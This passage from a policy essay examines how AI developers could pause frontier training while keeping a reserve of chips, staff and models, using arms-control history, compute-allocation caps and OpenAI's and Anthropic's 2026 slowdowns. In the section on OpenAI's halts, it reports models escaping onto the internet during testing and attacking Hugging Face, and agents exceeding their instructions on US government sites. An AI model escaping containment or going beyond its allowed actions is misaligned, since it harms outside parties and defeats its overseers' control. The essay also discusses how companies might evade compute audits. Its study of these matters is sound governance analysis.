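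The United States has announced no nuclear explosion since the order. On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. China is alleged to use this method to hide tests, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). The administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Both steps deal with detection, which a faster restart would not improve.

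### Insurance against cheating and votes for a treaty

The safeguards were meant to limit the damage if the Soviet Union cheated, but they also helped win over Americans who distrusted the treaty. A reserve can win over sceptics even if nobody uses it. Suppose a president is 80 percent sure the rival will show restraint, but the senators whose votes the president needs are only 60 percent sure. With the standard payoffs, the confidence threshold is 73 percent, so the president favours restraint and the senators oppose it. Ignoring the reserve's cost, a reserve that raises S from −4 to 0 lowers the threshold to 57 percent, so the senators favour restraint too.

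The four safeguards probably helped the Limited Test Ban Treaty pass in 1963. Two weeks before the Senate voted, Kennedy wrote to its leaders with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the safeguards. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It might have passed without them, but it would have been much harder to defend against the opposition of the Joint Chiefs.

There is less evidence that the reserve worked as insurance. The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric tests, even after American readiness had decayed, so the United States never learned how much the preparations would have helped. Safeguards also do not always win enough support for a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty despite Clinton's safeguards, after debating whether the country could maintain its weapons without tests and whether it could detect cheating.

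Critics make the more basic objection that the 1963 bargain kept the arms programme alive. Burr and Montford (2003) recount the criticism that the treaty helped weapons development by making underground tests routine. The record supports this. The Atomic Energy Commission raised its spending on weapons operations by 14 percent in one year to pay for readiness and extra underground tests. Roughly two-thirds of the 1,054 American nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

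One defence is that allowing underground testing made cheating less attractive. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the Senate in 1963 that the Soviet Union had less reason to test secretly in the atmosphere when it could test legally underground. By this argument, the exception reduced T. The treaty also greatly reduced fallout, which was one of its main purposes, but it did little to restrain weapons development.

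The criticism applies much more strongly to the underground tests than to the readiness programme. The underground tests continued the race, while keeping aircraft and an island base only preserved the option to race, at a modest cost. An AI agreement could likewise let the race continue if developers demanded permission to carry on most of their research in return for their support.

### Giving up biological weapons

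In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research. It had no programme for resuming production that was comparable to the test-ban safeguards. Both countries then joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons.

The Soviet Union cheated by secretly building a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

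The United States was clearly exploited when it gave up biological weapons, yet it's hard to point to any serious loss. Its nuclear arsenal is the most likely reason. Nixon reportedly told a speechwriter that the country would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. American planners also saw little military use for biological weapons, so restraining alone was never much worse than racing. A reserve of production plants would probably have added little protection, since the United States took well over a decade to discover the scale of the cheating.

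This outcome owed something to luck as well as to protection, because no war ever tested whether the nuclear threat would deter a biological attack. A nuclear-armed state that paused AI development could rely on similar protection only while its rival's AI could not disable its nuclear forces. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, that protection would fail when the state needed it most. An AI company has no nuclear arsenal, so its protection would depend much more on how quickly it could resume work.

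## Chips, staff and models as a reserve for a paused AI developer

An AI company that stops advancing its models still has nearly everything it would need to start again, including chips, powered data centers, trained models, data, and engineers who know how to use them together. Some of these stay useful for years, but knowledge of the best way to train a model becomes outdated within months because rivals keep finding better ways.

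### What keeps and what goes stale

Chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them. Alphabet has been writing off its servers over six years, and in 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was changing so fast. Under those schedules, servers lose 17 to 20 percent of their purchase price each year. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that such schedules were too long for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. If chips last only that long, a paused developer loses a third to a half of their purchase price each year.

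Training methods go out of date much faster. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to a November 2025 estimate. At that rate, a developer whose methods stand still for six months needs nearly twice as much computation as its rivals to get the same result, and after a year it needs about 3.5 times as much. It can recover some of this lost ground by reading published work, hiring people who kept working on training methods, or training its own model on a rival model's outputs (distillation).

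How much this matters depends on the rival. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At a rate of 3.5 times a year, a tenfold advantage equals about 22 months of algorithmic progress, so Anthropic could fall far behind either company in methods before it lost its lead. It has no such advantage over OpenAI, which spent even more. Spending is also not the only factor, since Scher and colleagues put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at only about six months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If so, the lead would shrink by less than a month for each month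 of a pause.

Buildings and power contracts hold their value well and are hard to replace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that projects take significantly longer to get from start to deployment as they use more computing power. A developer that gives up its data centres could wait years for new ones, so giving them up is a much bigger step than switching off the chips inside them.

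A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cost almost nothing to store, but a thief can copy them and give them to a rival. An unreleased model gives a paused developer something new to sell, as long as nobody releases a better one first.

| What the developer keeps | How fast it loses value | What limits a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 17–20% a year in company accounts, perhaps up to 50% | Getting them back from other uses |
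| Buildings and power | Slowly | A long wait if the developer has given them up |
| Model weights | Over months, as rivals' methods improve | Almost nothing |
| Unreleased models | Quickly once rivals release better ones | Safety testing |
| Data | Slowly, apart from data on recent events and users | Access to fresh data |
| Engineers | At once if they leave, over months if their skills go stale | Hiring and catching up with new methods |

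### Moving chips to other work

A developer can stop using its chips for research without switching them off. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes models more capable. The rest would be used for serving customers and for safety research. Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, which also published the Plan A scenario.

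The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including how many chip-hours it took, who ran it, and what hardware and data it used. For customers' jobs, the log also includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A project that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its hardware is idle.

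It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In Dean and Larsen's full web version (2026), each disclosure also gives an estimated error rate, lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describes about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. The disclosure would start as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers. Dean and Larsen want to move it as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as companies' financial disclosures.

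Their example shows the same company before and after it moves its chips. Safeguard classifiers are programs that check for misuse.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027, slightly stricter than this example, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the delay to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

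A tenfold cut in an AI company's research computing would make this kind of takeoff about six times slower, according to a separate estimate, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the effect scales smoothly, cutting capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent, as in the example, would slow takeoff by a factor of roughly 2.6.

The hardest part is telling capabilities work from other work, especially when the company wants to cheat. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably catch a company that does. Two of the evasions that worry them most, running research on somebody else's computers and mislabelling capabilities research, can also happen by accident. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 15 percent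 for capabilities research, the most a 15 percent cap allows, could be doing 40 percent more than it reports.

The alternatives need the same audits, though. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips depends on these audits. A company could break any rule by using computers that nobody is checking.

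### Why working chips make a cheaper reserve

Idle chips lose value and take up space in expensive buildings, and their owner still has to repay any loans used to buy them. Chips that serve customers have the same costs but bring in revenue and keep the company's technicians in practice, much as nuclear rocket research kept American test experts available in 1961.

The smaller reserve in the earlier example fell just short of making joint restraint the safer choice because it cost 1 unit to keep. If revenue from customers brings that cost below 0.5, the same reserve is large enough.

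Revenue would probably rise proportionally less than the number of chips serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 2.7 times as much computing power. If every leading developer increased supply this much at once, prices would fall.

A company can usually switch chips back from running models to training them, because general-purpose chips can do both. But training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and customers with long contracts will object to losing their service. A developer that wants a usable reserve should therefore keep its large clusters intact and sell some of their capacity on terms that let it take the chips back at short notice.

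If rivals publish the same disclosures, the paused developer will also learn sooner when it needs to restart. In the earlier timing model, joint restraint is the safer choice if detecting a breach and restarting take less than about 2.2 months in total. Fortnightly reports, if audited promptly, would leave roughly a month and a half for the restart.

The same approach can support a complete halt. The simplest option in Lifland and colleagues' paper is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder one reserves at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by hiding capabilities research in it.

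*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take chips for safety research from either capabilities research or customers. Taking them from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In Gan's main case, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

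This would appeal to a developer that is afraid of falling behind, because the developer would give up revenue but keep its position in the race. But it isn't restraint, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is not safe. The result also depends on safety research being able to use the extra chips productively at full speed, which many supporters of a slowdown doubt.

### Keeping the staff

Engineers can leave and take what they know to a rival. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, describes how staff could undermine a pause by continuing capabilities research inside the company, or by joining another company and speeding up its work. An engineer who joins a racing rival also slows the paused company's restart. The post argues that if a pause would anger many employees, companies have a strong incentive never to begin one.

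Much of the anger would probably be about money, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. If a pause halved the share price, an engineer paid $500,000 a year in cash and $1.5 million in shares would earn $1.25 million instead of $2 million, and a rival could offer the difference. Making up that loss for 1,000 engineers would cost $750 million a year. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so a leading developer could probably afford to keep its most important people through a pause.

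A company can reduce the problem in advance by paying staff more in cash or buying back their shares. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, another forum post, proposes that someone warn every new employee that the company plans to pause at some point and that their shares might then lose much of their value. The warning would deter some applicants, but those who joined anyway would have less reason to feel cheated.

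Staff also need work during a pause. The obvious choice is safety research, which could shorten the pause. The second post adds narrow AI, such as systems that predict how proteins fold or drive cars, and better products built on existing models. But a company that suddenly raised safety research from a few percent of its work to half would waste a lot of effort, because it would have too few projects, managers and experienced researchers. It would need to plan the move before the pause. Some critics also doubt that people who have spent years racing to build larger models should decide when it is safe to continue.

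An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more dangerous models, committed it to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could pause training or delay a release if necessary. During a pause, it would work on the missing safety measures, and its partners would keep access to existing models that had already passed safety evaluations. Larsen and Dean now propose something close to this. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

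Keeping staff is hardest for a developer that holds back alone. If all the leading developers hold back, fewer companies hire for capabilities research, and an engineer who leaves does less harm. A reserve of staff therefore costs most when rivals are exploiting the developer's restraint, which reduces the protection the reserve gives.

AI is also taking over some of this work. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, but agents can't resign, so a company that relies on them would depend less on keeping its engineers and more on keeping its chips.

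### OpenAI's two halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. Its August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons for slowing down. In July, two OpenAI models escaped onto the internet during an internal test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. There was also early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

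In the first, partial halt, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. The halt lasted two weeks, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By August 18 some of the work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. In the meantime OpenAI ran smaller training runs and tests of the models' behavior. It also moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company built a new monitoring system that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that monitoring would take about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

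OpenAI therefore kept nearly everything on the list above, including an unreleased model. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the halt would affect later ones. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

The second halt began on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government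 sites* (Condon, 2026). Four weeks later, the company announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026).

It's hard to tell whether rivals gained. Second-quarter revenue, which was $6.7 billion at OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, predates the first halt. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, a company whose methods didn't improve for four weeks would fall behind by about 10 percent, and OpenAI's did not stop improving. The two halts are good evidence that a leading developer can stop some training for a few weeks and start again. Much less can be inferred from them about a six-month halt, when staff and investors would have to decide whether to wait.

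Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word for what it had stopped and why. Liu reports that some online commenters suspected AI companies could blame safety for training runs that had simply gone badly. An audited disclosure could have shown how much computing power OpenAI moved away from capabilities research, but not why.

### A sudden jump after the pause

The most serious objection to keeping a large reserve is that it might only delay the danger and then release it all at once, which researchers call an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction suddenly ends or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been.

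A paused developer can catch up more easily if it has moved its chips to serving customers. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example lifted its cap overnight, capabilities research would rise from 19 to 64 percent of its computing power. That is a 3.4-fold increase, about as much as a year of algorithmic progress, and any chips bought during the pause would add to it. Some of the lost progress would take longer to recover, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

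Any reserve that lets a developer respond quickly to a cheating rival also makes a jump possible when the restraint ends. Companies could agree to raise the cap in small steps if they end the restraint together, which would prevent a jump after a successful pause. They would lift the cap at once only if one of them cheated, so a jump could still follow a breach.

### When a reserve is still racing

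Keeping a reserve can also gradually turn into racing. A company that uses 19 percent of its computing power for capabilities research still does a lot of it, and researchers can do some of the most useful work with very little computing power. A catalogue of past algorithmic innovations suggests that even strict limits on computing power would have allowed about half of them. A company could also use its best unreleased model to do research while claiming to hold back.

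This makes a simple ban on large training runs less attractive than it looks. A company could spend six months on experiments and then start a bigger run with better methods. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that six-month pauses in training would have significant downsides and recommends a hard cap on all the computing power a company uses for research.

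A different rule would deal with the unreleased models by letting companies use only models at least several months old for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge a cap on computing power about as good as this rule or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and the age limit has longer-lasting benefits. With both rules in place, a developer could keep its newest model in reserve without using it to build the next one.

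### Could AI development restart?

Some people have the opposite worry, that a pause would never end, for example because the developer ran out of money. Investors value AI companies for the models they expect them to build, and might leave if a company stopped building. OpenAI's loss in the second quarter was nearly twice its revenue, so it needs investors' money even without a pause. If investors left, the company might have to sell its chips and let its engineers go, which would leave it with no reserve. Using chips to serve customers reduces this risk because it brings in revenue while the company cuts research spending. A developer like Anthropic, which told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July, is better placed to wait.

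Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects more mildly that stopping AI progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but thinks that choosing how fast to go is different. This favours a cap, which a company or government can tighten or loosen, over a complete halt that somebody has to decide to end.

The other version is about politics. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, who thinks politics would make it "virtually impossible" to end a pause. On this view, developers would foresee the problem and have more reason to cheat. But antra also thinks someone would break any ban on training new models within three or four years. If both claims are right, AI development would resume, and only the developers that obeyed the law would stay stopped. A developer that believes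 this will expect restraint to set it back much more than a temporary delay would, and a stock of chips will not reassure it if the law forbids their use.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the risk of never restarting is low. A pause can last for decades, though. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, even though it has kept the ability to resume. But hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories wanted more tests, whereas customers, investors and armed forces all want better AI. OpenAI restarted within weeks because the decision was its own. A government-imposed pause would be harder to end unless it lapses automatically, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has proposed.

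## Short pauses, conditional promises and exit clauses

A developer can also limit its losses by promising less. It can slow down slightly, stop for a few weeks, or keep the right to start again if its rivals keep racing. Unlike a reserve of chips and staff, a limited promise costs nothing to maintain. But rivals have less reason to rely on a promise that is easy to get out of.

### Restraint in small steps

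The best-known version of this idea is graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, which the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing, and invites a response. It continues for a while if no response comes. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger, but if it takes advantage, the first side resists just enough to restore the balance. Osgood insisted that no step should reduce a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so that a failed attempt could never be fatal.

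President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Within days Nikita Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would stop building strategic bombers, and the two countries signed the test ban treaty that August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment". Both sides gave up little, since the United States had already finished a series of atmospheric tests and bombers were losing importance to missiles. The steps were therefore safe to take, but weak evidence of what either side would do when more was at stake.

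Making a step smaller doesn't change the confidence needed to justify restraint. A step one-tenth the size has one-tenth the possible gain and one-tenth the possible loss, so with the standard payoffs the threshold stays at 73 percent. Small steps help because they reveal something about the rival before much is at risk.

Suppose both developers are racing and one takes a visible first step. If the rival matches it, they go on to full restraint and each gains 6 (R − P). If the rival doesn't, the first developer goes back to racing, having lost only a fraction f of the 8 units that full restraint alone would have cost. With q as the probability that the rival will follow, the attempt is worthwhile when:

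6q > 8f(1 − q)

A developer that goes straight to full restraint needs a 57 percent chance that its rival will follow. If its first step is a tenth of that size, it needs only a 12 percent chance. This assumes that a rival willing to match a small step will also match a large one. A rival could instead match the small steps and cheat on the large one, so the later steps should also be small.

### How long should a trial pause last?

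A short pause works the same way. In the earlier timing model, a party that restrains alone loses 2 units each month, so it loses 2m units if it pauses for m months and nobody joins.

| Length of pause | Loss if nobody follows | Chance of others following that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 14% |
| 6 weeks | 3 | 33% |
| 3 months | 6 | 50% |
| 6 months | 12 | 67% |
| 12 months | 24 | 80% |

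Whether others follow also depends on how long the pause lasts. Rivals can easily wait out two weeks, and a government would need longer than that to arrange talks. The best trial pause is probably a few months long, if the developer can afford it. If nobody responded to a much shorter pause, the reason might only be that they didn't have time.

The closest historical precedent is discouraging. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to join it. Mikhail Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the Reagan administration refused to join and carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. It lost little by trying, though, and in 1986 it let American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site, which helped to show that monitoring on Soviet soil was possible.

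### Treaties with a way out

The naval treaties of the 1930s had more precise exit clauses. In the London treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. An "escalator clause" therefore allowed any of the three to exceed a limit if it thought new shipbuilding by an outside power threatened its security. It had to tell the other two how much it wanted to add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. This let the three countries raise the limit on one class of ship while keeping the limits on the others.

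In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a second London naval treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937, and Japan refused. American designers had planned for this by choosing turrets that they could replace with larger ones, so their new battleships got 16-inch guns. Britain had the same right to use larger guns, but it had already ordered 14-inch ones and kept them because changing them would have delayed its ships.

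The three governments abandoned the tonnage limit on weaker evidence. In February 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building larger battleships, and Japan would not answer. They took the refusal as sufficient reason to invoke the treaty's escape clause and raised the limit to 45,000 tons that June. Japan was in fact building ships of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The clause kept the three countries from being bound by a limit Japan did not observe, but it did not deter Japan, which had already decided to leave the treaty system.

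Nuclear treaties usually have a broader exit clause. The 1963 test ban allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice if the country itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, announced it again in 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

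A notice period warns the other side when a party openly withdraws. But a party that cheats can ignore it, while an honest party that waits for it to expire remains exposed. In the timing model, joint restraint stops being the safer choice when exposure exceeds 2.2 months, so a three-month wait would be too long even if the honest party detected the cheating and restarted instantly. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring long notice for ordinary withdrawal and none after a proven breach.

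Proving a breach of a treaty can take much longer than the notice period for leaving it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not leave it until 2019.

### Competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks

AI companies have written exit clauses into their own safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

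This is much like an escalator clause, but it also limits how far the response can go. If every company had the same clause and followed it, no company could become less careful than the least careful one, though each could still end up only slightly more careful than that.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a looser condition. It made the company's adoption of the safeguards depend partly on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, but set no minimum.

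Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training if it lacked the safeguards that a dangerous model required, but a footnote allowed an exception. If a rival was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protection, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

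In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development when it believed it had a significant lead, for as long as the lead lasted.

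That promise limits the possible loss almost perfectly, since a company that stops only while it is ahead cannot fall far behind. It may also require almost no pausing, because *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is likely to have less than a month of lead to use up when it matters most. A rival also can't verify whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so the promise gives the rival little to rely on.

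### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The main objection to slowing down alone, already familiar that summer, was that it would hand the lead to China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this fear among American companies and policymakers. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to try to answer this objection. Berkowitz reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the plan within hours, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it that evening.

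*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, only the first of which is unilateral. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. The third would bring in authoritarian governments, mainly China's.

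Amodei also put a limit on the slowdown, which caps the possible loss. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, Amodei wrote. He puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, while the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company acting alone can therefore safely slow down by weeks, but the companies together could slow down by months.

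The country's margin may be wider than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. The argument would weaken if export controls failed, or if China could pool its chips and the United States could not.

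The first step worked much as Osgood would have hoped. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised to follow. Later that month, a White House accord with the leading companies encouraged similar measures across the industry. The first step was visible, easy to copy and required little sacrifice. Because it slowed nobody down, it doesn't show that rivals would match one that required more.

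David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that if they did not, they were seeking favourable regulation or trying to influence an election. Antitrust law gave them little reason to wait. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the key element of the relevant offence is an agreement between competitors, which a unilateral pause does not involve. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

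### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced a small unilateral slowdown. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

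Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delay is probably shorter than it sounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

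A delay that barely slows a company also costs it little. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though other news may have contributed. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become. The essay supported the idea of pacing but was not a matching delay.

Outsiders also could not be sure what Anthropic had given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could help settle such questions if they are allowed to publish their findings.

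### Should a company stop alone?

In the autumn, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the idea of companies stopping without any assurance about their rivals in a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which he defined as having no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's argument. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He also thinks that many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C, his name for everything else. Under Plan C, the companies that take the danger most seriously stay ahead, use their lead for safety work, and release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. They couldn't do this if they quit the race now.

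In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's later explanation that his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If his first and second choices both fail, Alexander sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He compares asking it to surrender to asking Ukraine to stop fighting, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace objects that these analogies assume a better side worth supporting. If one militia plans a coup and a second plans to seize power first to prevent it, a government that stops the first has no reason to reward the second.

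Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. It defines the pause to suit its own organization, moves its staff to alignment and products, and asks other companies and countries to join. If they don't, it resumes training.

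Alexander's argument is strong against leaving the race for good but weak against a short pause. RogerDearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, defended Anthropic's position with the example that stopping alone is a bad bet if things would go well with 80 percent probability under Anthropic and 60 percent under a rival. But a company loses those 20 percentage points only if pausing makes it lose the lead, and a pause of a few weeks need not do that.

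Irving also disputes the idea that a company would more readily agree to a conditional pause, which takes effect only if others pause too, than to an unconditional one. In a simple game, the conditional promise seems obviously easier to make because it exposes the company to less risk. But it commits the company to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and Irving thinks companies rarely act on such evidence.

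If OpenAI had promised in October to pause as soon as Anthropic did, its lawyers, researchers and investors could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining counted as a pause, since other research continued. Those who wanted to keep going could easily argue that it didn't. A company that pauses unilaterally only has to decide about its own work, not whether another company's delay counts.

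Irving's plan only partly avoids this problem, because the company must eventually judge whether enough others have joined. A fixed end date helps by limiting the loss, since training resumes by default if the evidence is still unclear then. But this also makes it easier for rivals to wait, so the company should probably say beforehand what would persuade it to extend the pause.

Lifland proposes the same sequence for a country. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a pause that stayed within that lead would not be enough by itself. A week after his November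 essay, Amodei still insisted on an agreement first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

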